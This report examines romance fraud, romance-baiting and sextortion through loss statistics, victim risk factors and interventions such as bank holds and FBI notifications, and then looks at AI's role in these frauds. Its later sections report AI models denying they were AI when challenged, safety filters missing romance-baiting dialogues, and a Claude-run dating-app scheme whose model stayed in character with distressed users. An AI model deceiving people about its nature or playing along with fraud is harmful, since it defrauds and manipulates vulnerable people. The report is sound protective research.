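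So people can comply without confident belief, but Booth apparently needed some hope, since she never paid while certain that Donnie was fake. Her case is exceptional, which gave journalists good reason to choose it. Still, some of Whitty's interviewees carried on after the police told them the truth, and the Associated Press reports that victims often realise someone is lying to them long before they break off contact. A friend who warns such a victim that her lover is fake may be telling her something she already partly knows.

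### Investments instead of emergencies

In the older kind of romance fraud, the fraudster poses as a lover who needs help. In romance-baiting, the fraudster builds a close online relationship over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment, often in cryptocurrency. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) divides romance-baiting into contact, trust-building and financial exploitation. This is close to Whitty's sequence, except that the fraudster offers an investment opportunity instead of inventing a crisis.

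*Fake it till you make it* (Asyalı, Frank and Hölzmer, 2026) examines 26 romance-baiting training manuals that had circulated among fraudsters, mostly in Chinese. This fills a gap, since Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan note that none of the ten earlier models drew on offenders directly. The manuals treat the work as sales and call victims customers. They tell workers to find out a target's age, job, marital status, home and car, and to reveal invented troubles gradually, because intimacy that comes too early seems suspicious. If a target doesn't want romance, some manuals recommend friendly talk about family and children instead.

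Asyalı and colleagues match these tactics to seven psychological theories, including attachment theory. The match shows that the fraudsters have a fairly sophisticated idea of what people want, but the tactics may not work for the reasons the theories give, and workers may not follow the manuals.

As a pretext for getting money, an investment avoids several weaknesses of an emergency. A plea for money gives the victim an obvious reason for suspicion, as when Booth told Donnie that money seemed to be the main thing he wanted from her. The romance-baiter appears to want nothing and offers to share a skill. The victim appears to be putting money into their own account, where it seems to grow. The manuals also advise workers to leave the decision to the victim, who then feels in control. Instead of rushing to pay a lover's hospital bill, the victim rushes for fear of missing a rare chance.

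The main difference is that the fraudster lets the victim make a small investment and withdraw a "profit" before encouraging larger ones. The withdrawal proves only that someone is willing to give up a small sum, which an honest broker and a patient thief would both do, even though it looks to the victim like a sensible test. In the trust game too, a partner who planned to cheat in the last round would have good reason to be generous earlier.

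AARP describes a woman who received a cheque for $100,000 as a "return" after about six weeks of contact. She doubted it was real, so she went to the police, who dismissed her concerns, and then to the bank that had issued it. The bank correctly told her that the account was legitimate, but the cheque came from another victim of the same fraud. She had been more careful than most people would be, and her inquiries made the fraud look more convincing.

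Both kinds of fraud rely on the relationship, but in different ways. A person who pays for an emergency acts out of affection, while a person who invests acts mainly on a belief about money, which affection makes easier to accept and harder to question. The investor may also hope for a future with the correspondent, as the manuals encourage, so pulling out of the investment would seem like leaving the relationship. The older Spanish prisoner fraud also combined affection and money by offering readers a man to rescue and a share of his fortune.

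### When fear replaces affection

Sextortion, or blackmail with intimate images, can follow a romance fraud once affection stops producing money. In a few of Whitty's cases, fraudsters recorded victims on a webcam and later threatened to send the video to their families and employers. Tech Times UK's *Disabled Mum Loses £167,000 After Six-Year Online Romance* (2026) reports that a British woman sent about £167,000 to a fictional American serviceman. When her savings were gone and she was in debt, the fraudsters threatened to publish intimate photographs of her, and eventually sent them to her daughter.

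Researchers disagree about how often romance fraud involves sextortion. According to Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan, some studies found none, while others made it central to their models. Embarrassed victims may not tell an interviewer or the police about it, so the studies that found none may have missed some cases.

Sextortion is coercion, and it requires much less from the victim than romance fraud does. The victim only has to believe that the blackmailer has the images and would send them, and doesn't have to like the blackmailer or believe anything about who they are. A blackmailer who already has the images can therefore skip the months of courtship. Much of the victim's isolation comes from shame, because asking a friend for help means telling the friend about the pictures.

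A blackmail victim also has the opposite aim from Booth, who paid to keep Donnie in her life: the victim pays to be rid of someone. Paying is a poor way to do this because the blackmailer can keep a copy of the material and ask for more money. The victim complies with almost no trust in the blackmailer, whose promise to stop they have every reason to doubt.

In practice, fraudsters mix the two approaches. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan list threats to end the relationship, threats of self-harm and long silences among the ways fraudsters overcome resistance. Donnie's warning that he might die abroad was a threat of this kind. It could work only on someone who still cared about him, whereas a threat to publish photographs works just as well on a victim who hates the fraudster.

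## Who gives in, how often, and what stops them?

Jean Booth answered a message from a romance scammer and paid him for months. Most people who get such a message never send money. Crime statistics mainly record people who lost something, so they are a better guide to the damage than to how often fraudsters succeed.

### What the loss totals count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) totals the complaints sent to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. In 2025 the centre received 23,159 complaints of confidence and romance fraud, with losses of $929 million. It received about three times as many complaints of investment fraud, with more than nine times the losses. The averages in the table are losses divided by complaints.

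| Type of fraud | Complaints, 2023 | Complaints, 2025 | Losses, 2023 | Losses, 2025 | Average loss, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence and romance | 17,823 | 23,159 | $653 million | $929 million | $40,100 |
| Investment | 39,570 | 72,984 | $4.6 billion | $8.6 billion | $118,500 |

The two categories are hard to separate. A victim of romance-baiting loses money in a fake investment, so the complaint may count as investment fraud even though it began with a courtship. An FBI agent told NBC Miami that most victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud think they are investing with a trusted friend or romantic partner. The $929 million is therefore probably well below what people lost to scammers who posed as friends or romantic partners.

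Blackmail earns much less per complaint. The FBI's breakdown of sextortion by age covers about 64,000 complaints and $44 million, or less than $700 per complaint. People in their twenties made the most complaints. Many victims presumably refused to pay, and young people have less money to take.

### How many people lose money

Surveys can reach victims who never complained. Gallup surveyed a representative sample of 5,173 American adults for *United States of Scams* (2026). Six percent said they had been scammed out of money in 2025, which would be about 15 million people, and 24% said it had happened at some point in their adult lives. These figures cover every kind of scam, including fake online shops. The median loss was $500, but a few very large losses pulled the average up to $5,578.

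Only 13% of the scams were reported to federal law enforcement or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. Among victims who made no official report, 75% thought reporting would not get their money back, 64% thought it would not prevent future scams, and 58% were unsure where to report. Embarrassment also keeps people from reporting romance fraud in particular, according to *The Mental Health Impacts of Internet Scams*. Some victims can't report a fraud because they don't yet know about it.

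Estimates of the full cost vary widely. Gallup estimates from its respondents' answers that American adults lost about $68 billion in 2025. The headline figure in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* covers only reported losses. The article adds that the FTC thinks the true cost for 2024 could have been as high as $195.9 billion. Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* multiplies the FBI's total by 7.1 to get $148.2 billion.

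A multiplier of this kind overstates total losses if victims report large losses more often than small ones, and Gallup found that they do. Federal authorities received reports of 20% of scams that cost $2,000 or more, compared with 3% of those that cost under $125. Gallup's own total is based on a few hundred victims, so a handful of very large losses could change it a great deal.

We can only roughly estimate the number of victims of romance fraud alone. Gallup found that 7% of scams reached federal law enforcement. If that rate held for romance fraud, the FBI's 23,159 complaints would represent about 330,000 victims, or roughly one American adult in 800. The true number could be lower, because people report large losses like these more often, or higher, because victims may be too ashamed to report.

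Success is much rarer when measured per attempt. In Gallup's survey, 41% of adults said that someone tried to scam them at least once a day. Every 100 adults therefore face at least 15,000 attempts a year, and about six of them lose money, or one victim for every 2,500 or more attempts. People can only count the attempts they notice, so the real rate is probably lower. People reject nearly all of these attempts, as Mercier would expect, but a quarter of people have been scammed at least once.

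### One worker and 50,000 targets

A fraudster can profit at such rates if each attempt costs very little. The Associated Press obtained records from Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers had taken to a scam centre in Myanmar, and ABC News carried the story as *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026). Koorimannil posed as Ella, a 28-year-old woman from Singapore. Supervisors, who walked between the desks with electric batons, gave him four days to make each person fall in love.

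In one month he targeted about 50,000 people in at least 17 countries, among them a widowed tailor in Kurdistan and a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people at once, using software built on American AI models. The records don't include the share of targets who paid. He targeted nearly 1,700 people a day, so most of them probably got no more than a message or two.

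The next table shows what a month like Koorimannil's could bring in. The success rates are invented. The first two payments are Gallup's median and average losses, and the third is roughly the FBI's average loss for romance fraud. Many of his targets lived in countries poorer than the United States, so the smaller payments may be more realistic.

| Share of 50,000 who pay | Victims | At $500 each | At $5,578 each | At $40,000 each |
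|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | 1 | $500 | $5,578 | $40,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | $2,500 | $27,890 | $200,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | $25,000 | $278,900 | $2 million |

The success rate at which the fraud breaks even is:

break-even rate = monthly cost ÷ (people targeted × average payment)

Suppose that one worker's food, guards, rent and software cost $2,000 a month, and each victim brings in $500. The centre then needs four victims a month to cover its costs. That is one in 12,500 if the worker messages 50,000 people a month, but 8% if the worker writes to only 50. A fraud that loses money when each letter takes an hour can therefore be profitable when a worker sends thousands of messages a day.

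The success rate also depends on the stage at which counting starts. Qurium's *The Milking* analyses leaked files from call centres in Georgia, Israel and elsewhere that sold fake investments. Of the people who registered on the fake platforms, 7% made a first deposit, usually about $250. That is far above any plausible rate for unsolicited messages, but these people had already answered an advertisement and handed over their details. Agents then telephoned them for months, asking after their families and hobbies. According to Qurium's *Scam Empire FAQ*, at least 32,000 people paid at least $275 million in total, an average of about $8,600 each. Victims managed to withdraw only 2% of what they had deposited.

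In 2012 the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argued that some fraudsters make their first message implausible on purpose, so that sceptical readers drop out and the fraudsters spend time only on the people most likely to pay. A low response to the first message may therefore be intended.

### Who is at risk?

Researchers usually look for risk factors by comparing victims with other people after the fraud. The results are hard to interpret because a fraud can leave a person lonelier, poorer and less confident, and because fraudsters choose whom to pursue. In Qurium's files, an agent quickly dropped a 21-year-old, apparently because she had little money. A survey would count her as someone who had avoided losing her savings, though she had not recognised the fraud.

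**Age.** Gallup found similar victimization rates in every age group, although many people think of the typical victim as old. Yang, Zhang and Yu (2024), in *Age differences in trust and fraud*, conclude that researchers have not agreed on whether older people are defrauded more often. *The role of social-psychological factors of victimity on victimization of online fraud* found that victims in China were younger than non-victims.

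Older victims tend to lose more. According to the FTC, people aged 60 and over were less likely than younger adults to report losing money to fraud in 2023. Among those who did report a loss, the median was $1,450 for people over 80 and $804 for people in their seventies. Across all the crimes in the FBI's 2025 figures, the average loss was about $38,000 for people over 60 and $5,000 for people in their twenties. This must be partly because people over 60 have more savings.

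**Loneliness and habits.** *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors* analysed 823 older Americans who had already lost money to fraud. Each additional point on a loneliness scale was associated with 46% more frauds. Playing the lottery was associated with 50% more, and everyday habits that the researchers classed as risky with 44% more. People in their seventies and eighties reported no more frauds than people in their sixties. Because everyone in the sample was a victim, these figures describe who falls for fraud often, which may differ from who falls for it at all. All the factors together explained 23% of the variation in the number of frauds.

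**Impulsiveness and gullibility.** The Chinese study found that impulsive and trusting people were more likely to be victims, as were people who had been through more bad experiences. *Psychological Processes of Telecommunications Fraud* (2026) found no significant effect of poor self-control after the researchers allowed for other traits. Each step up the gullibility scale went with 2.57 times the odds of being a victim. A step up in "truth-seeking", the willingness to follow evidence to an unwelcome conclusion, went with about half the odds. But the confirmed victims were all students, and people who have just lost money to a fraudster may well rate themselves as more gullible than before.

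Beliefs about love may matter more than age or sex in determining who falls victim to romance fraud. According to a summary of Whitty's research republished by the SCARS Institute, only romantic beliefs distinguished victims from other people, especially a tendency to idealise a partner. Middle-aged women filed more reports but were no more likely to be victims. *Romance Scams* cites other research that found victims were mostly middle-aged, well-educated women who were impulsive and prone to addiction, so the question is still open. Idealising a partner is also one of the four processes in Walther's hyperpersonal model, and text alone would give people who idealise readily the most room to do so.

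**Earlier victimisation.** Ten percent of Gallup's respondents had lost money to scammers more than once. If scams struck adults at random, with 24% losing money at least once, only about 3% would have lost money twice or more. Some people are evidently much more exposed or more easily persuaded than others. Fraudsters also cause repeat losses by going back to past victims. Qurium found call centres working through lists of people whom other centres had already robbed.

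### Are victims unintelligent or isolated?

Studies disagree about whether victims are less educated than other people, so they give little support to the idea that victims are stupid. Gallup found that victims were somewhat more common among people without a bachelor's degree, and the Chinese study also found that victims had less education. But *Psychosocial characteristics of victims of special fraud among Japanese older adults* describes two large American studies of older people, one in which victims had fewer years of schooling than other people and one in which they had more. Both American studies found that victims were more depressed.

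Cole (2024), in *Scammed by Love*, surveyed 31 American victims of romance fraud, of whom 22 had a college degree. They had lost an average of $133,647. Cole found them through community groups and social media, and educated people may be more willing to answer such a survey, so the sample can't show that a degree raises the risk, but it does show that a degree doesn't guarantee protection against very large losses. *What is a capable guardian to older fraud victims?* suggests that educated people may spend more time online, where fraudsters can reach them, or overestimate their ability to recognise fraud. The first explanation is hard to reconcile with the study of 823 victims, in which people who were online more often reported fewer frauds.

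Schooling is only a rough measure of intelligence, and some kinds of mental decline probably make people easier to deceive. Still, one of the victims Gallup interviewed was studying cybersecurity, and another was an accountant whose office calls companies to confirm details before paying them. Both lost money to sellers or advertisements on social media. They had the relevant knowledge, but nothing prompted them to use it while shopping.

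The belief that victims are isolated has more truth in it. Lonelier people were defrauded more often, even after the researchers accounted for age, money and habits, and a lonely person has more to gain from a daily correspondent. But many victims have families, and Booth had sisters and friends who told her the truth. It may matter more whether a victim tells family or friends about the correspondent and listens to what they say.

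### Warnings, second opinions and delays

General warnings help a little, and for a limited time. In a field experiment published in 2014, Susanne Scheibe and colleagues telephoned past fraud victims and warned them about a particular scam. Two or four weeks later, a researcher who had worked in telemarketing called them with a mock scam. People who had heard a warning were less likely to accept the offer outright, even if the warning had been about a different scam. A warning about the same scam produced more flat refusals, but its effect faded over the weeks. Jeremy Burke and colleagues later found that short online lessons also made people less willing to invest in frauds, and that a reminder made the effect last longer.

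Both teams tested an offer from a stranger, but a romance-baiter spends weeks on friendly conversation before mentioning an investment. By then the warning may be old, and the target sees the stranger as a friend. *What is a capable guardian to older fraud victims?* reports that people who sought advice from official fraud-information sites were no safer than others. Some of them may have gone to those sites because they were already in trouble, so this doesn't prove that the advice is useless.

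Checking with a second source works well if the source is independent of the fraudster. One woman in Gallup's interviews had lost her cats, and a caller told her that one of them needed surgery costing about $780. Her husband rang the city police, who told him it was a scam. Another woman sent $60 after a fraudster took over a friend's social media account and asked for help, as the friend sometimes did. A telephone call to the friend would have exposed the fraud. A third woman checked before applying for a freelance job and found an active company website and a professional networking page with profiles of employees. These seemed to confirm the offer, but fraudsters can create or copy such pages.

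It is much harder to check a remote lover's claims with a second source, because he has no office to ring and no mutual friends. Relatives can help by asking questions before the relationship becomes important. One man told Gallup that since his mother lost money to a fake text message, she has shown him every message from a bank and waited for him to come home before acting. This probably protects her well, but it is a burden on him. For it to work against a false lover, she would have to be willing to show her son letters from a man she loved.

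Banks can step in later, when the money moves. In 2025 the FBI asked banks to freeze funds in 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion, and they froze $679 million, or 58%. Many of these cases involved business email fraud or stolen bank accounts, whose victims usually want the payment stopped as soon as they learn of it. Speed is essential because fraudsters launder the money abroad at once. Across all the scams in Gallup's survey, two-thirds of victims recovered nothing.

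Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual while they investigate. A delay takes away the urgency that fraudsters rely on and would probably have helped the woman who sent more than £90,000 over one weekend to a man who claimed to be in danger. It would have done less for Booth, who paid for months and had plenty of time to think. A delay is useful if someone uses it to give the victim new information.

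### Telling victims while the fraud is under way

Since January 2024, FBI agents in Operation Level Up have used complaint data and other methods to identify people who are sending money to fake cryptocurrency investments, and have then contacted them, often by telephone. The FBI notified 3,780 victims in 2025, and 78% of them had not known that they were being defrauded. The share was almost the same in earlier counts, at 76% in a report by NBC Miami and 77% in a summary by the law firm Orrick (2025).

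The FBI estimates that its calls saved these victims $226 million in 2025, or about $60,000 each. By its account, agents stopped one man from cashing in $750,000 of retirement savings and one woman from selling her house to invest $500,000. They also referred 38 people for help because they were at risk of suicide. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* puts the total since the calls began at more than 8,000 victims and $500 million saved.

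The savings depend on how much each person would otherwise have sent, which nobody can observe, and the FBI gives no comparison with similar victims it didn't call. But more than three-quarters of the people it called were unaware of the fraud, even though they had already paid, had been in contact with the fraudster for months and lived in a country full of warnings about scams. Levine's theory predicts this, and also predicts that a third party's warning about a specific correspondent should work better than general advice.

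Bayesian reasoning, which Levine and Street use to describe how people judge honesty, helps explain why a call from an official can persuade a victim when her sister's warning does not. Suppose that after a year of messages Maria thinks the odds that Tom is honest are 99 to 1, and her sister says he is a fraud. Sisters also worry about honest men, so Maria may think such a warning is only five times as likely if Tom is lying as if he is honest. The odds fall to about 20 to 1, and she remains 95% sure of him. If an agent instead shows her that the account she paid belongs to a known gang, she might think that evidence a thousand times as likely if Tom is lying, and her confidence would drop to 9%. These numbers are invented, but a victim who reasons this way can ignore her family without being irrational.

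A genuine call from the FBI to a fraud victim resembles another fraud. The call centres in Qurium's files had "recovery" agents who posed as financial regulators, told victims that criminals had robbed them, and offered to return the money for a fee. A victim who distrusts the real agent is following good advice, and she can verify the call by ringing the bureau on a number she has looked up herself.

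The FBI's programme for notifying victims is also small. In 2025 it notified about one victim for every 19 complaints of investment fraud, and most victims never file a complaint.

### Why warned victims carry on

Some victims carry on even after they know about the fraud. FOX 26 Houston's *Operation Level Up* says that victims who report the fraud themselves don't always break off contact afterwards. Booth kept paying, partly to avoid losing Donnie.

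The fraudster can also answer the warning. Gallup's interviewee with the missing cats said that the callers had a perfect answer to every question, which slowly removed her doubts. A fraudster posing as a lover can also say that jealous relatives have always tried to come between the couple. He repeats his answers kindly every evening, while the victim hears the warning only once, from someone who may be angry with her.

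Accepting the warning is painful because it means admitting that the savings are gone, that the relationship was never real and that the relatives were right. Continuing lets the victim put off all three admissions. Victims of investment fraud can instead decide that only this company was dishonest. Some people in Qurium's files had lost money to one fake platform and then signed up with another because they wanted to try again with a "serious" one.

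For such victims, more information may not be enough. Since July 2025, a law in Singapore has let the police order banks to restrict a person's transfers for 30 days if they believe the person is about to pay a fraudster and attempts to dissuade the person have failed. The order limits payments without changing what the victim believes. It also overrides an adult's decision about her own money, and the police will sometimes mistake an honest recipient for a fraudster.

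### Laws that make chatbots identify themselves

As of late 2026, several laws also require chatbots to disclose that they are AI. Since 2019, California has banned bots that hide their artificial identity to sell something or influence a vote. A second Californian law, in effect since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors at least every three hours. Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to tell users of any age that they are talking to an AI, both at the start and every three hours.

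The European Union's AI Act is broader. Since August 2026, companies that provide AI systems meant to talk to people have had to design them so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

Even when companies comply, people told their partner is an AI still grow closer to it. New York requires a reminder every three hours, which at least addresses the problem that people stop thinking about the label, but nobody knows whether it makes much difference to a user who has become attached.

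Criminals will ignore these laws. In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints that involved AI, with losses of $893 million. In Gallup's survey, victims said that 12% of scams had involved AI or a deepfake, and they presumably didn't notice it in some others. The laws could slightly help fraudsters, because people who get used to chatbots that announce themselves may assume that a correspondent who doesn't is human.

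## Can an AI win and use trust better than a human operator?

A fraudster who ignores the disclosure laws can pass a chatbot off as a person. Whether this is worth doing depends on how well the chatbot does against the workers who now write the messages. *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, by the computer scientist Gilad Gressel and colleagues, is the most direct attempt to compare them. It combines interviews with people from scam centres, a week-long experiment and a test of the filters that might catch such conversations.

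### What scam workers use AI for

Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam centres in South-East Asia. Of these, 115 had done low-level work, most as victims of trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

The researchers worked out who did what in one division in Myanmar, with about 300 staff, from insiders' accounts, staffing data and floor plans that trafficking victims had sketched. About 87% of the staff looked for targets and won their trust through friendly, mostly scripted conversation. The other 13% managed the operation, ran the technology, laundered the money and steered victims into the fake investment. Once a target seemed to trust a worker, the worker handed the conversation to someone more senior. One worker never learned how the victims lost their money, because another team always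 took over first.

The 87% figure comes from a single division, and other centres may be organised differently. The paper's summary nonetheless treats the figure as the share of scam labour that AI could readily take over.

The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT every day to polish their wording, translate messages and draft replies. One who spoke no English preferred it to ordinary translation software because it could write in different emotional tones. Most of the insiders also described software that swapped a worker's face for another during short video calls, so a whole team could share one false identity.

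Other investigations also found scammers using AI. In *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal, two Burmese men described using ChatGPT in other compounds. C4ADS (2026), a security organisation in Washington, examined two sets of AI tools that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines used. One set could translate more than 100 languages. According to ABC News, scammers who bought these tools took in tens of millions of dollars, though nobody knows how much they would have taken without them.

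None of the insiders described a centre that had automated the weeks of trust-building. Some centres used bots to send greetings, and a person took over when someone replied. The interviews could easily have missed a fully automated fraud, because the researchers found their interviewees mainly through charities and networks of survivors. Such a fraud needs few workers, so there would be few survivors to interview.

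### Seven days with two strangers

In early 2025, Gressel and colleagues tested whether an AI could build trust on its own. They recruited 32 volunteers, mostly through the first author's university, and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer was to text two people on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes each per day for seven days. One of the two was actually an AI, which ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with OpenAI's GPT-4o in a supporting role.

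The human and AI partners had similar invented identities and followed week-long plans based on fraudsters' manuals. The conversations were friendly rather than romantic, with no calls, pictures or links. The researchers added software that let the AI message at the hours a person would, recall earlier conversations and sometimes write first. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. An ethics board had approved the deception. The researchers watched for signs of distress and told participants the truth at the end.

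Twenty-two people finished the week. On a five-point scale, their overall trust averaged 3.78 for the AI and 3.31 for the human, according to *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026). The overall score combined several questionnaires, and the AI scored higher on each. The p-value in the table is the probability of a gap at least this large if people trusted both partners equally. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

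| Measure | What participants rated | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Whether the partner would keep promises | 0.076 |
| Emotional trust | Whether they could confide in the partner | 0.004 |
| Trust online | Whether they felt able to trust the partner and share personal details | 0.085 |
| Connection | Whether the chats made them feel closer, happier or less lonely | 0.020 |
| Overall | The combined score | 0.007 |

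The AI's lead was clearest on the questions about being listened to and feeling connected, which are partly about affection. The lead was less certain on keeping promises, which matters more when someone asks for a loan. With only 22 people, though, the differences between the rows could easily be due to chance.

The AI also got more compliance, though the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on trust. About 46% of participants (roughly ten people) installed the app the AI recommended, compared with 18% (roughly four) for the human's app. The paper calls this difference significant but reports no test of it. Everyone received both requests, so whether the difference is significant depends on how many people installed both apps. A gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, and about 18% of the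 time if none of them did.

Participants sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the AI. One called it a very good listener, and another said talking to it was "almost addictive". It may have won partly by giving people more attention rather than by being more skilful. Either advantage would be useful to a fraudster, but if attention was part of the reason, a human with more time might close some of the gap. Attention is probably not the whole explanation, because the hidden AI in Kleinert and colleagues' experiment did better on personal questions even though its answers were about as long as the humans'.

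### Why nobody noticed until afterwards

Greenberg reports that only one participant concluded without help that a partner was an AI. Several others had doubts that soon passed. One participant became suspicious because the replies were so caring, asked about it, and accepted the explanation that the partner was typing between work projects. When the AI forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, an apology for being forgetful satisfied the participant.

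Yet when the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly said which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more obvious than they were. That bias can't explain the participants' accuracy, though it may explain why they felt sure. Guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so participants must have noticed real differences between the partners without concluding that one was an AI.

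Levine's truth-default theory predicts this. The participants had the evidence all week but used it only when a third party gave them a reason to. They also had a human to compare the AI with and knew that exactly one partner was artificial. Maria has only Tom, so a general warning that some correspondents are machines would help her less.

### Which way the limits cut

Ten of the 32 volunteers dropped out, for lack of time or interest according to the researchers. In a real fraud, people who lose interest escape, so leaving them out makes both partners look more effective. If all ten would have refused both requests, the compliance rates would fall to about 31% for the AI and 13% for the human. The withdrawals distort the comparison between partners less, because everyone talked to both, unless people left because one partner bored them.

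The human partners in the experiment were people from the university with six hours' training. Professional fraudsters have months of practice and strong reasons to succeed, so the experiment probably exaggerates the AI's lead over a skilled fraudster. It may be a fairer comparison with an ordinary trafficked worker, who is often tired, writing through a translator and chatting with dozens of people at once.

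The human recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity app, so that participants would not notice two identical requests. But the AI had mentioned two days earlier that it was helping a friend improve the app, so installing it could seem to participants like a favour to someone they liked. This could have inflated the AI's lead. Swapping the apps for half the participants would have shown whether it did.

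The participants had little to lose by installing a free app, and they knew they were in a university study. Both facts make compliance more likely, so the 46% figure is very weak evidence of how many people would hand over their savings. The request does resemble a step in real scams, since romance-baiters often ask victims to install a fake investment app.

The researchers required people to keep talking, so the study left out the stage when most targets of a real fraud stop replying. The study also lasted only a week. More time might have deepened the bond, but it would also have given the AI more chances to contradict itself. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long study, people found a warm AI slightly less engaging as the weeks passed, though they grew sadder at parting from it.

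Gressel and colleagues argue that their educated, digitally experienced volunteers were harder to fool than most victims. That is doubtful, since education seems to give little protection against fraud. People who volunteer to make friends online may also be more open to strangers than average.

Both models in the experiment were current in early 2025, and much better ones have appeared since, so the experiment probably underestimates how well an AI can now hold such a conversation. Newer models may also be more likely to refuse the work or say that they are AIs, so they won't necessarily be more useful to a fraudster even if they converse better.

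Given these limits, there is good evidence that an AI can befriend people by text over a week at least as well as a briefly trained person can. The evidence that it does better than an experienced fraudster is weak, and there is no evidence about large sums of money.

### What the safeguards missed

AI companies generally train their models to admit that they are AIs when someone sincerely asks. Gressel and colleagues tested three models playing the invented friend with five direct questions or challenges, using each one 20 times per model. In all 300 attempts, the models denied being an AI or stayed in character.

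The team has since tested newer models. Greenberg reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro never admitted to being an AI, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 admitted it when a user objected that the deception was unethical. But when the user simply asked, as most people with a passing doubt about a friend presumably would, ChatGPT admitted it in fewer than half of the conversations and Claude never did.

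The researchers also tested three filters that developers use to screen conversations. They had GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-baiting dialogues, each covering a week of contact and trust-building but no theft. Experts on this kind of fraud checked 40% of them. For comparison, the researchers produced the same number of tax scams, online-shopping scams and ordinary chats. The table shows the share of each that the filters flagged.

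| Conversation | Meta's Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI's filter | Google's Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online-shopping scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The filters flagged some romance-baiting dialogues, but for reasons unrelated to the scam. OpenAI's filter, for example, classed some affectionate teasing about awkwardness as harassment. Gressel and colleagues therefore count the true detection rate as zero.

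Two of the filters look for abusive or toxic language and missed the other scams as well, so their failure here is less significant. Llama Guard's failure is more informative because it caught most of the cruder frauds. A fake tax demand contains threats and a request for money, whereas the early weeks of romance-baiting contain questions about lunch and sympathy over a bad day. If a human takes over before anyone mentions money, the AI company may never see the messages that would reveal the fraud.

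A more sensitive filter would run into the problem of base rates. Suppose one in 1,000 friendly conversations is fraudulent, and a filter catches 90% of the frauds but wrongly flags 1% of the honest conversations. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would flag 90 fraudulent ones and 999 honest ones, so about 92% of its warnings would be wrong. Gressel and colleagues suggest looking at how a conversation develops over weeks, for instance whether quick intimacy leads to talk of money. This should reduce false alarms, but only where one company can see both stages.

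Anthropic told Greenberg that the experiment did not reflect its current safeguards. It said it now tests every new model on simulated romance scams, and that Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately in 97% of them. The researchers replied that those tests probably include the request for money. If so, both sides could be right, because a model may refuse to ask for an investment but still spend a month befriending the target.

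### Dating apps full of artificial people

The largest known case of AI courtship relied on dating apps and needed no fake investment. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 of these apps, aimed at Americans and advertised as fully human. About three in four profiles were AI characters running on Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people.

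That is about 94 messages per person, or nearly seven a day. Jean Booth and the fake paratrooper exchanged 44 a day between them, so the average user was probably much less involved than she was, though some may have come close.

The AI wrote to users without human help, moved each conversation through a series of stages and put off requests for photographs or video. The studio also recruited real people and mixed their profiles with the artificial ones. These recruits made live video calls and followed users on social media, which reassured users that the apps were genuine. An AI helped the recruits too, offering three replies to each message so that they only had to pick one.

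Human staff could have handled this volume, but at a much higher cost. Someone who sent two messages a minute for 12 hours a day would send about 20,000 in two weeks, so the studio would have needed nearly 120 such people to match the AI. The division that Gressel and colleagues mapped in Myanmar had more than twice that many workers in conversation roles.

Users had a limited allowance of messages and matches, and paid for more with coins bought in the app. They were paying to keep talking, as users of an honest companion app might, but the studio lied about who was replying. Each payment was presumably small, and nobody had to persuade users to hand over their savings. The case is therefore good evidence that an AI can hold people's interest at scale, but it does little to show that an AI can extract large sums.

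Anthropic doesn't say how many users paid, how much they lost or how many suspected the truth, although the studio kept track of users who seemed to. The possible harm also went beyond money. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, users disclosed serious illness or acute distress. The model identified the potential harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

Anthropic chose this case as one of its most notable and warns that such cases are not typical. It can also see only how criminals use its own models, so its reports would not include similar frauds that run on freely downloadable models.

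### The Cambodian networks

In the frauds OpenAI has described, people did more of the work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network it calls "Date Bait", very likely in Cambodia, that targeted young Indonesian men. Social media ads for a supposed dating agency led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. Human operators then continued the conversation on a messaging service, with help from ChatGPT and some automated messages.

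Once a man seemed to trust the receptionist, a "mentor" took over and pressed him to pay for a series of increasingly expensive tasks, such as a hotel deposit. The mentors were people, but they used ChatGPT to write and translate their messages. Gressel's interviewees described the same handover, except that here AI also helped with the last stage.

The network also used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and to produce daily reports listing how much money the scammers hoped to take from each target. For a criminal business that works across languages, this office work may be as valuable as better flirting.

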